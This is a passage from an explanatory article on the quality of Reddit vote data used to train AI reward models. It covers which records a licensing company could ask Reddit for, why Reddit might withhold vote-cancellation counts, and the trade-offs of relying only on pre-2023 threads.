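A company that pays for the text could also ask for the evidence. The following records would deal with most of the problems that a developer can't solve from outside, without naming any voter.

| Record | What a developer could do with it |
|---|---|
| Times of posting, editing and each reading of the score | Compare replies at the same age and find the earliest copy |
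| Number of votes cancelled on each item | Drop pairs in which false votes may have attracted genuine ones |
| Account status, including bans and the [App] label | Remove bot text without losing people who simply left |
| Type of human check passed, if any | Treat a passkey as weaker evidence than a one-per-person credential |
| Separate totals for verified and unverified voters | See whether the two groups disagree |

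The number of cancelled votes would be the most valuable record, because a developer could then measure directly how much false votes change a reward model. It isn't publicly known whether any licensed dataset includes such records.

Reddit has reasons to withhold the counts. Vote sellers could use them to learn which methods still work, although a delay of a few months would make the counts less useful to them. The counts would also show advertisers where false votes had been a problem. Reddit earned $625 million from advertising in the first quarter of 2026, and it attracts advertisers partly by presenting its conversations as genuine. But it already publishes the daily total of cancelled votes as proof that its defences work, and a buyer paying millions is in a good position to ask for more detail.

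### Using only older data

Using only threads from before 2023, as SHP does, avoids most chatbot text but not false votes. In 2017, according to Novaknown, a Forbes journalist paid an agency $200 to push a fake story up Reddit. In 2018, Reddit banned 944 accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, 282 of which had earned some karma. In 2019, it banned 61 more accounts and a subreddit over another Russian operation, which had spread leaked documents about UK-US trade talks.

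Older data also goes out of date. It can't contain a good answer about a programming library released in 2025 or a change in the law last spring, and an answer that deserved its votes in 2019 may now be wrong. Tastes change too, as shown by a model trained only on votes up to 2018, which was less accurate on newer jokes. Reward models now have to score text from current chatbots, and older threads can't show how readers respond to those chatbots' habits.

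A mixture may work better, with older threads for general qualities such as clarity and newer ones for facts that change. The older threads would still need checking for votes that Reddit has since cancelled. Until March 2027, a developer with access to the API can compare the old scores with the current ones. After that, the developer will probably need Reddit's permission.
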